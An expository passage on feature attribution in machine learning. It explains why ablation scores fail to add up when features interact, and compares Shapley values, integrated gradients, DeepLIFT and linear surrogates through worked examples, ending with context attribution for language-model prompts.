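Conditional removal can create interactions even in a linear model when features are redundant in the data. In the earlier example, the two features are identical, but the model f = x₁ uses only the first. The expected output for the input (1, 1) is 0.5 with neither feature known and 1 with one or both known. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which explains why both features scored 0.

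### Curvature alone is harmless

It is common to blame the gap on nonlinearity, but that isn't precise enough. The model x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear, yet at (3, 2) with a zero baseline its scores are 9 and 2, and the total change is 11. Each feature can follow any curve it likes, as long as the model adds the results:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

In an additive model, replacing one feature changes the output by an amount that does not depend on the other features, so all interactions between features are zero.

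The scores do not add up to the change in output when the model applies a nonlinear function to several features together. For example, the model (x₁ + x₂)² equals x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, and replacing either feature with a baseline of 0 removes the last term. At (3, 2), the scores are 25 − 4 = 21 for x₁ and 25 − 9 = 16 for x₂. They add up to 37, but replacing both features changes the output by 25. The difference is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 because both scores include the 2x₁x₂ term.

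For a smooth model with two features,

J({1, 2}) = (x₁ − b₁) × (x₂ − b₂) × (the average of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ between the baseline and the input).

The derivative in this formula measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as the other feature moves. For x₁² + x₂ it is zero everywhere. Because the formula multiplies the two features' distances from the baseline, moving the baseline halfway towards the input cuts the interaction in a product such as x₁x₂ to a quarter. A baseline close to the input therefore tends to give a smaller gap, but it also leaves less change to explain. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the formula for the internal components of language models in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

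Features can interact even when the gap is zero, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Consider f = 3x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. The scores are 3, 1 and −1, which add up to the total change of 3, although x₁ interacts with both other features. Removing x₁ and x₂ together reveals their interaction, because the output falls by 3 while their scores add up to 4.

*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) measured interactions in a real network between pairs of messages passed from one layer to the next. The median size of these interactions rose steadily with depth, from 0.007 to 0.097, and at the deepest stage 9% of pairs had an interaction larger than 0.5. Positive and negative interactions were equally common at every depth, so they would largely cancel in a sum.

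The same paper compared the effect of deleting each of the most extreme messages with that message's conductance, a gradient-based score. Although the median ratio of the two stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 at every depth, the share of messages for which they agreed within a factor of two fell from 90% at the first stage to 39% at the last.

### How networks create interactions

A ReLU creates an interaction whenever it combines several features and removing them moves its input across zero. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either feature is missing, so it acts as a logical AND with an interaction of +1. The redundant network above contains the same kind of unit with the signs reversed. Shrikumar and colleagues also show that one ReLU can compute the smaller of two numbers, since min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 2), removing either number lowers the minimum from 2 to 0, so both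 score 2 and the sum is twice the total change.

Saturation has a similar effect even when the function is smooth. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are −2 + 3x₁ + 3x₂. For the input (1, 1), the log-odds are 4 and the probability is 0.98. Removing either feature lowers the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 0.73, and removing both lowers them to −2 and 0.12.

| Output explained | Score of each feature | Sum of scores | Total change |
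|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The features act separately on the log-odds but not on the probability, which levels off near 1, so either feature alone can produce most of the increase. Some of the gap may therefore depend only on whether the researcher chose to explain the log-odds or the probability. With more than two classes, softmax also makes otherwise unrelated features interact. If fur affects only the dog logit and whiskers affect only the cat logit, the probability of "dog" still depends on both, because softmax divides by a sum over all the classes.

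Attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different tokens, uses softmax to assign each token a weight so that the weights sum to 1. It then takes the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, so each token's influence depends on which other tokens are present.

A simplified review classifier might output the average of its word values. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "moving", each worth 3, and a start marker worth 0 that is always present. The output is (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. Deleting either word gives (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and deleting both gives 0. Each word therefore scores 0.5, so the scores add up to 1, which is half of the total change of 2.

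Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove this observation formally in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. An additive model has to change its output by a fixed amount each time a text repeats the same word. But an attention layer that averages any number of identical vectors returns that same vector, so the output can't change. They show that no transformer of this kind can represent an additive model, however many layers it has, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output.

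The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each word's position in a real transformer. With them, a network could in principle compute the text's length and undo the averaging, though Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size can't do this in practice. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose true log-odds were a sum of word weights. As the word "perfect" was repeated more times, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. Texts made up of a single repeated word would have been very rare in the training data for both kinds of network, so their rarity alone doesn't explain the difference.

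The theorem compares texts of different lengths, so it applies most directly to ablation by deletion. Suppose that in the toy classifier a placeholder worth 0 replaces each word and gets the same weight. The output is then 2 with no words replaced, 1 with one replaced and 0 with both replaced, so each word scores 1 and the scores add up to the full change of 2. In a real transformer, the weights depend on the words, so inserting a placeholder, like deleting a word, usually shifts attention among the remaining words. But the size of the interactions still depends partly on how the researcher removes a word.

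### What a patch score contains

Researchers often ablate patches instead of pixels, and the same subtraction shows what they measure. Ablating a patch G removes every part that needs at least one of its pixels, so

score of G = the sum of J(S) over all sets S that share at least one pixel with G.

The score of a patch G includes the independent effects of its pixels, the interactions among them, and their interactions with pixels elsewhere in the image. It counts each effect or interaction once, however many of the pixels involved lie in G. The patch's score therefore generally differs from the sum of its pixels' scores. In the study room, the desk and the lamp score 2 each, but removing both at once lowers the rating by only 2.

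If separate patches cover the whole image, the gap between the sum of their scores and the total change is

Σ (number of patches that S touches − 1) × J(S), over all non-empty sets S.

Interactions between features in the same patch no longer contribute to the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. With the desk and the lamp in one patch and the book in another, the scores are 2 and 5, and the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. Putting all three objects in a single patch removes the gap, but the one remaining score gives no information about where the evidence is. Larger patches don't always give a smaller gap, because merging features can remove an interaction that was cancelling another.

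When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. One plausible reason is redundancy, since a small square leaves enough of the object visible for the network to recognise it.

No rule can recover the pixels' scores from the patch's score. For example, suppose a patch has two pixels, both equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. The patch's score is 1 for each of the models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = x₁ × x₂. The pixel scores are (1, 0) for the first model, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. Colouring both pixels with the patch's score is right only for the product, and giving each pixel half is wrong for all three models. Deng and colleagues object to the colouring because it credits pixels with interactions they take no part in. The objection does not apply if readers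 treat the patch as the smallest unit the map describes.

### Sensitivity-n

The gap compares the sum of the scores with the change in output from removing every feature. Ancona and colleagues extend this comparison to groups of any size. An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, their scores add up to the change in output from removing the group. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. Ablation satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition, since each score is the measured effect of removing one feature.

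They compared ablation with four methods based on gradients or on passing scores backwards through the network, and stated that none of the five satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. There are too few scores to match every change in output. An input with twenty features has only twenty scores but 1,048,575 non-empty groups of features, each with its own change in output.

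The proof in "Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" relies on the claim that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal changes the output by a different amount than the sum of their separate removals. The model x₁² + x₂ is a counterexample. At (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, removing x₁ changes the output by 9, removing x₂ changes it by 2, and removing both changes it by 11. Ablation therefore satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n in this model and in every other additive model.

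Ablation scores add up to the change in output for every group of features if and only if all interactions between two or more features are zero. If the scores add up for every group, each output v(S) equals f(x) minus the scores of the missing features, so no set of features contributes anything jointly. The claim that all five methods agree does depend on linearity. For example, multiplying the slope by the input, one of the other four methods, gives x₁ a score of 6 × 3 = 18, whereas ablation gives 9.

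Ancona and colleagues also measured how badly the property fails in networks of the time, using handwritten digits, small colour photographs, ImageNet and film reviews. For about 1,000 inputs per dataset, they drew 100 random groups of each size, from one feature to about 80% of the features, and computed the correlation between the sum of a group's scores and the actual change in output. For ablation, the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew in every experiment, though it stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups in simple networks. All the methods had a correlation near the maximum for almost every group size only in a very shallow network for film reviews, in which each word contributed almost independently.

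A high correlation is a weaker result than Sensitivity-n, because the correlation would be 1 even if the scores of every group added up to twice the change in output.

Ablating one pixel at a time can miss the effect of removing many together. In one of Ancona and colleagues' digit images, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of a handwritten zero, while ablation did not. Removing pixels in the order of their ablation scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients order changed it more. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but that removing many of them does.

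### How large the gap is in newer models

The gap between the summed scores and the change in output can be large enough to change the conclusion. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which move information between words, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They measured the output as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and replaced the heads' activity with activity recorded on a prompt with different names.

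Replacing the 26 heads that earlier researchers had linked to this task lowered the output by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These drops add up to 6.19, but replacing all 144 heads lowered the output by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 prompts, replacing all the heads lowered the output less than replacing just the 26. The other 118 heads raise the output when the 26 are intact, but shift the model towards the wrong name once the 26 are replaced, so replacing the 118 as well raises the output by 1.08.

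In the same model and task, a different choice of heads gives a gap in the opposite direction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the separate effects of eleven heads add up to 0.67, while ablating all eleven together lowers the output by 1.30. Some of these heads compensate when others are ablated, so ablating them one at a time makes the group look about half as important as it is. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to roughly the effect of ablating them together.

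Researchers can also misread such results. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablating features three at a time in a model trained on single-cell data. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 measurements and larger in 0.14%. For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect was 0.59 times the sum. The paper attributes this to redundancy and concludes that the model has no mechanisms that require several features at once.

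That conclusion doesn't follow. The study-room formula contains such a mechanism, and its joint effect of 5 is also smaller than the sum of the individual effects, 9 (a ratio of 0.56), because removing the lamp adds nothing once the desk is gone. Redundancy makes the joint effect larger than the sum, if redundancy means that each feature is enough by itself.

Interactions can also be small. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) tested how subtle cues in a prompt influence a language model, for example by filling each slot in a list with one of two animals, and found that the cues' effects on the logit were largely additive. This doesn't contradict the theorem about attention, because the number of slots never changed and the output was a logit, not a probability. For long inputs, though, *SPEX* (2025) found that explanations with interaction terms identified influential passages better than every method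 it tested that scores features individually.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far the combined effect of features departs from the sum of their separate effects. The method switches random subsets of internal features on and off, fits the best additive model to the outputs, and reports the fraction of the output variance that the model does not explain. A value of 0.05 means that separate effects explain 95% of the variance. The value is zero if everything after the tested features is linear apart from a constant.

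Ablation scores can be uninformative even when the remainder is low, because they can differ from the best additive fit. In the redundant network with two features, the remainder is one third when each feature is on half the time. The best additive fit gives each feature an effect of 0.5, but both ablation scores are zero.

### Is the gap a defect?

Deng and colleagues consider this repeated counting a flaw. One of their principles for a faithful attribution is that a method should count each interaction exactly once, but ablation counts an interaction among a set S of features |S| times, once for each feature. In their tests on small digit networks, methods that followed all their principles usually predicted the output's response to input changes better than methods that didn't. They add that following the principles doesn't make an attribution ideal.

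In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) give a reason for tolerating scores that don't add up to the change in output. Scores with the right sum can still lead to wrong predictions about what happens when an input is removed. In their hypothetical example, an AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and assigns weights of 1, 1 and 2 to three test results. A doctor might then expect it to recommend 2 units for a patient without the third result, but it recommends 3.

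They prove that no method can always give an explanation that is simple, matches the model's output exactly and stays the same for every input. Only the model itself could do the last two, and it is too complicated to count as simple. They argue that an explanation can still be truthful about the part of the model it covers, even if it doesn't match the output. Their formal definition of truthfulness applies to fitted approximations, not ablation scores, but the distinction between being truthful and matching the output is useful for ablation scores too.

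An ablation score measures exactly how much the output changes when one feature alone is removed. The desk's score of 2 and the lamp's score are both correct, as are the two zeros in the redundant network. But the desk and lamp scores are not separate shares of the rating, and the zeros do not mean that both features can be removed together. Measuring that effect requires running the model without both.

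Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using interactions as a diagnostic. When there is a large gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, a ranking of single features may miss mechanisms that only joint ablation can reveal.

Some uses, however, require shares that add up to the whole change. If a bank must tell an applicant how much each entry on the form contributed to a rejection, contributions that add up to 180% of the change will be confusing. Dividing the study room's 5 points among the book, the desk and the lamp requires a rule for splitting the 2 points they produce together, and ablation doesn't provide one.

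## Methods whose scores do add up, and what they give up

The quickest way to make ablation scores add up to the total change is to multiply them all by the same number. The study-room scores of 5, 2 and 2 sum to 9 and the total change is 5, so multiplying by 5/9 gives 2.78, 1.11 and 1.11. The ranking stays the same, but the book's score of 2.78 is now less than the 3 points it adds to an otherwise empty picture, because rescaling shrinks the independent effects as well as the interaction.

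In the redundant network both scores are zero, and no multiplier can turn a sum of 0 into 1. Scores with different signs cause a worse problem, because rescaling can reverse them. The model f = 4x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂ gives 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Ablating x₁ lowers the output to 1 and ablating x₂ raises it to 4, so the scores are 1 and −2. They sum to −1, so the multiplier has to be −2 to make them sum to 2, and the rescaled scores are −2 and 4. Now x₁ seems to oppose the output and x₂ seems to support it.

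Another repair is to spread the gap evenly, but this can change the scores of features the model ignores. Subtracting 4/3 from each study-room score gives plausible results of 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔. If the picture also contains a plant that the model ignores, the scores are 5, 2, 2 and 0, and splitting the gap of 4 four ways changes them to 4, 1, 1 and −1. The plant gets a negative score because of an interaction it isn't part of. A better rule would divide each interaction only among the features involved in it.

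### Shapley values

The Shapley value is such a rule. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The calculation starts with every feature at its baseline value, restores the features one at a time in some order, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. It then averages each feature's credit over all possible orders, of which there are six in the study room example.

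| Order of arrival | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, desk, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Book, lamp, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Desk, book, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Desk, lamp, book | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lamp, book, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Lamp, desk, book | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |

Every row sums to 5 for a simple reason. If the features arrive in the order 1, 2, …, n, the credits are

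[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1, 2}) − v({1})] + … + [v(N) − v(N without n)].

Each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, leaving only v(N) − v(∅), the total change. Every order gives this sum, so the average over orders does too.

Many orders put the same features ahead of feature i, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

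The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The ablation score is the term in which i comes last, and its weight is 1/n.

The orders also show how the rule divides interactions. J(S) enters the output when the last member of S arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. Each therefore gets an equal share:

φᵢ = the sum of J(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i.

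The book gets its independent effect of 3 plus a third of the interaction of 2. In the redundant network, each feature gets 1 − ½ = ½. The plant gets nothing.

Other rules could also produce the right sum, but Shapley proved that only his meets all four of these requirements: completeness, equal scores for interchangeable features, a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output, and additivity (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). Sarpong and Commey recount the proof, which is short when written in terms of interactions. Take a model that outputs 1 if all the features in a set T are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T must score zero, and those inside are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally. Since v is a constant plus a weighted sum of such models, with the interactions J(T) as the weights, additivity then determines the scores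 for v.

The requirements apply to v, though, and don't specify how to compute it. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) popularised Shapley values for machine learning under the name SHAP, but left open which replacement values to use.

### Sampling instead of trying every subset

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact algorithm that works for every model is unlikely. Decision trees are an exception, because TreeSHAP computes their exact values in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. For other models, researchers usually estimate the values by sampling.

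| Estimator | What it samples | Do the scores sum by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| ApproShapley | Random orders, each of which gives a credit to every feature | Yes |
| IME | Separate random orders for each feature | No |
| KernelSHAP | Random subsets, to which it fits an additive model | Yes |
| Multilinear sampling | A probability q, then subsets that include each other feature with probability q | No |

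ApproShapley applies the procedure from the study-room table to a random sample of the rows. For twenty features and 100 orders, it needs 19 model runs per order, plus one each for the intact input and the baseline, which all orders share, for a total of 1,902. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders.

IME needs about twice as many runs for the same number of credits because it can't reuse outputs from one feature to the next, but it can take more samples for features whose credits vary a lot between orders. Its scores miss the right sum by a random amount. Spreading this gap evenly across the features is a good idea here because the gap is only sampling error, and Chen and colleagues report that the correction always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values.

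In Chen and colleagues' benchmark on tree models, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled subset with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, IME and a one-feature-at-a-time version of multilinear sampling did better, probably because they used fewer samples on features that hardly matter. To test this explanation, they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, and the adaptive methods were affected least.

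### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids subsets altogether. Its score for a feature uses the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x).

The ablation score is the same product, but the average is taken while feature i moves alone and the others stay at their original values. Moving all the features together makes the scores add up. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from b to x gives f(x) − f(b), and integrating each feature's term gives its score, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(b). In practice, a computer uses a finite number of points, so the sum is slightly off. If it's far off, the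 line needs more points.

For f = x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each point on the line has the form (t, t), with t running from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which averages ⅔, and the slope for x₂ is x₁² = t², which averages ⅓. The Shapley values are ½ and ½. Deng and colleagues prove that integrated gradients divides each product term in proportion to the powers of its features, whereas Shapley values divide it equally.

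| Model and input, zero baseline | Ablation | Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study room at (1, 1, 1) | 5, 2, 2 | 3⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 3⅔, ⅔, ⅔ |
| Redundant network at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ |
| The smaller of x₁ and x₂ at (3, 2) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Shapley values can't distinguish x₁² × x₂ from x₁ × x₂ here, because they depend only on the outputs with each feature fully on or off, and these are the same for both models. Integrated gradients also uses the points on the line between the baseline and the input. In the last row, x₂ is the smaller number along that whole line, so it gets all the credit, even though setting x₁ to zero would also make the output zero. The two methods divide the same total by different conventions, so neither answer is wrong.

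### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, produces complete scores from one run on the input, one on the baseline and one backward pass. It compares each neuron's values in the two runs, then assigns credit backward from the output. An early version, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), describes giving each neuron credit in proportion to its share of the change in the neurons it feeds.

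In the redundant network, the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, while the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The output changes half as much as the sum, so DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of ½, even though the gradient at the input is zero. DeepLIFT scores also change smoothly where gradients jump. For ReLU(x − 10) with a zero baseline, gradient times input jumps from 0 at x = 9.9 to 10.1 at x = 10.1, while the DeepLIFT score rises from 0 to 0.1.

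The drawback is that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the basic DeepLIFT rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second, though both pairs sum to 1.

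### Linear surrogates

LIME's linear fit to random ablations works as follows.

1. Draw random sets S of features to keep, and put the rest at their baseline values.
2. Run the model on each altered input to get v(S).
3. Give more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original.
4. Fit g(S) = c + (the sum of φᵢ over the features in S), making the weighted squared errors as small as possible.
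5. Report the coefficients φᵢ as scores.

The coefficients always add up to g(N) − g(∅), the change in the fitted model's output from the fully ablated input to the intact one. This equals the total change in f only if the fit has the same error on both inputs. If f is additive, the fit is perfect given enough samples and no penalty on large coefficients, so the two changes are equal. In other cases, the sum of the coefficients usually differs from the change in f.

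KernelSHAP makes its scores add up by requiring the fit to be exact for the empty set and the full set of features. It gives every other set S the weight (n − 1) / (C × |S| × (n − |S|)), where n is the number of features, |S| is the size of the set, and C is the number of sets of that size. With twenty features, a set of one or nineteen gets nearly 50,000 times the weight of a set of ten. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when the fit uses these weights and includes all subsets.

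The choice of weights matters a lot in the study room. The table compares the true ratings for all eight combinations of objects with the ratings that each list of scores predicts when used as an additive model.

| Fit | Constant | Book, desk, lamp | Sum | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intact input and single removals | −4 | 5, 2, 2 | 9 | 1.87 |
| KernelSHAP weights | 0 | 3⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 5 | 0.91 |
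| Equal weights | −½ | 3½, ½, ½ | 4½ | 0.50 |

The first row is plain ablation, which is therefore a special case of a linear surrogate. It is exact for the intact picture and each single removal, but it predicts a rating of −4 for an empty picture. Equal weights give the smallest typical error, but the scores don't add up to the right total because each member of a three-way interaction gets only a quarter of it. In an interaction among ten features, each would get 1/512, so the scores would leave out almost all of the interaction.

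### What a complete score doesn't predict

A feature's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing that feature. In the redundant network, removing a feature with a Shapley value of ½ leaves the output at 1 rather than lowering it to ½. In the study room, the desk and the lamp have Shapley values of ⅔ each, but removing either lowers the rating by 2.

Features can also have the same Shapley values in opposite situations. The product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline has Shapley values of ½ and ½, just like the redundant network. But the ablation scores are 1 and 1 for the product and 0 and 0 for the network, because removing either feature reduces the product to zero and leaves the network's output unchanged. Computing both Shapley values and ablation scores is therefore more informative than computing either alone.

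Enouen and Liu prove a general version for Shapley values with conditional removal, showing that the values fully determine which model in a class produced them only if no model in the class has interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, Shapley values are generally trustworthy there. If it falls well short, as it did on a bird-classification task, users should be wary. Matching predictions is the stronger evidence, since two models can be equally accurate and still work differently.

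Completeness doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline either. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives ½ to each input, but with the baseline (1, 0) it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, though both pairs sum to 1.

Making the scores add up doesn't solve the problem of off-distribution inputs. Shapley values rely on inputs with about half of the features missing on average, and integrated gradients uses blends of the original input and the baseline. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the original input and the baseline, though the baseline itself may be off-distribution.

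### Efficiency against consistency

The earlier result of Zhang and colleagues is that no simple explanation can both match the model's output, which they call efficiency, and stay the same for every input, which they call consistency. In their setting, the inputs are all the versions of one original with some features removed. Shapley values are efficient but not consistent. For the full study room, the book scores 3⅔ and the desk ⅔, but for the picture without the lamp, the book scores 3 and the desk 0.

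Zhang and colleagues also quantify the trade-off. If a method uses different explanations for different groups of inputs, its total error plus the total distance of its explanations from their average is at least the error of the best single explanation. For additive explanations of the study room, that lower bound is the 0.50 in the table above.

A compromise is to use several explanations, each fitted to a group of similar ablated inputs. When at most one of 16 image regions was masked, nine such explanations had 31.8 times lower error on ImageNet photographs than integrated gradients. The comparison favours the new method because, unlike integrated gradients, it fits its explanations to masked images and includes interaction terms.

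### A limit on what the scores can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, which applies to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

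The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near x, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. Three one-feature models illustrate this, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The smaller of 2x and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The smaller of 3x and 4 − x | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

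Any complete method must give all three models a score of 2, but a small increase in x raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. A rule based only on the scores must treat all three the same way. Its probability of correctly labelling the first model as rising therefore equals its probability of wrongly labelling the third as rising, which is no better than guessing.

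Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The argument also requires a class of models flexible enough that a model's behaviour near x can change without changing the score, and baselines that don't all lie in the small neighbourhood the question is about. Neural networks easily meet the first condition. The result is a worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for every model.

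Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey aren't quite right to summarise it as saying that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores. It also applies to plain ablation, because ablation scores are complete and linear for additive models, including the three above. For small enough changes, users can answer the question with the gradient or by running the model again with a slightly higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach of deciding exactly what the explanation is for, then querying the model about that.

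*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on complicated models, although a single bend is enough in the one-feature example. It proves another impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Reporting the interactions

The most direct way to do this is to report the interactions themselves. For the study room, the list has two entries: 3 for the book, and 2 for the book, desk and lamp together. This list predicts the ratings of all eight combinations exactly. For the redundant network, the list is 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, which shows that removing just one feature doesn't change the output.

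The full list is impossible for long inputs, so most methods stop at pairs or triples. Even then, twenty features have 1,140 triples, and the 196 patches of an image have 19,110 pairs. For the scores to still add up, the larger interactions must be assigned to the sets that are reported. The Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to sets of features, divides them equally among the largest of those sets. If it stops at pairs in the study room, the book still scores 3 and each of the three pairs gets ⅔. These scores have the right sum, but they imply that removing the lamp lowers the rating by 1⅓ instead of 2. Enouen and Liu prove a corresponding limit for Faith-SHAP, another extension, which is fully informative when it stops at sets of size k only if the models have no interactions among more than k features.

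Zhang and colleagues instead fit a polynomial with interaction terms to random ablations, with a penalty that pushes unneeded terms to zero. They measured the distance between each method's terms, up to triples, and the model's own. On film reviews, the polynomial's distance was 0.54 with pairs and 0.17 with triples, compared with 1.39 for SHAP and 5.34 for LIME. On photographs, it was 0.66 with pairs and 0.25 with triples, compared with 2.02 for SHAP and 0.74 for LIME.

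The measure suits the polynomial, which estimates these same terms. But the other methods' results show that adding interactions doesn't guarantee a better description. On film reviews, the Shapley–Taylor index scored 7.01 and Faith-SHAP 15.53, far worse than SHAP's single scores. On photographs, they scored 0.47 and 0.43, better than the polynomial with pairs.

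## Removing parts of a language model's prompt

Redundancy is especially common in language model prompts. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents to answer a question, paste the best few passages into the prompt and ask the model to answer from them with citations. The passages all come from one search, so they often repeat each other. One way to check what the answer depends on is to remove a passage and measure the effect. Researchers call this use of ablation "context attribution".

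A language model's output is text, so the score needs a number to stand for it. The usual method keeps the model's original response fixed and measures how likely the model is to write exactly that text. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. The score of passage cᵢ is

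aᵢ = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without cᵢ).

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, one passage gives the year, and the model answers "It opened in 1932".

| Token | Probability with the passage | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| opened | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1932 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.65 | 0.034 |

The passage makes the response 19 times as likely, so its score is log 19 = 2.94. The model doesn't have to generate new text to compute this, because one run over the prompt and the response gives the probability of every token.

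Some researchers divide the score by the number of tokens in the response, which gives 0.74 here. This makes responses of different lengths easier to compare and doesn't change the ranking of passages for one response. But in a long response, small changes across many other tokens can outweigh the change in the one token that states the fact. Someone who wants to know where the year came from can compute the score on the year alone.

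### Ways to take text out

Deleting a passage usually leaves a readable prompt, but deleting a word often doesn't. For example, deleting "bridge" from "When did the bridge open?" leaves "When did the open?", which is ungrammatical. Sometimes the result is grammatical but means something else. Deleting "not" from "Do not open the valve" reverses the instruction, so the score measures the difference between two opposite instructions, neither of which is a neutral baseline.

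Deletion also shifts all later text to earlier positions, which affects a language model's computation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, avoid this by leaving the token in place and removing it from the weighted averages of every attention layer. For the other tokens, this is exactly equivalent to deleting the token while keeping their original positions.

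A placeholder such as "[removed]" keeps the remaining text in roughly the same position, but it can cause missingness bias, because a model may treat it as a sign of censorship. A neutral paraphrase is less conspicuous. Replacing "The bridge opened in 1932" with "The bridge opened some time ago" removes the year but keeps the topic and the grammar, so the score measures only what the year contributed. But somebody has to write the paraphrase, and each wording is a different baseline.

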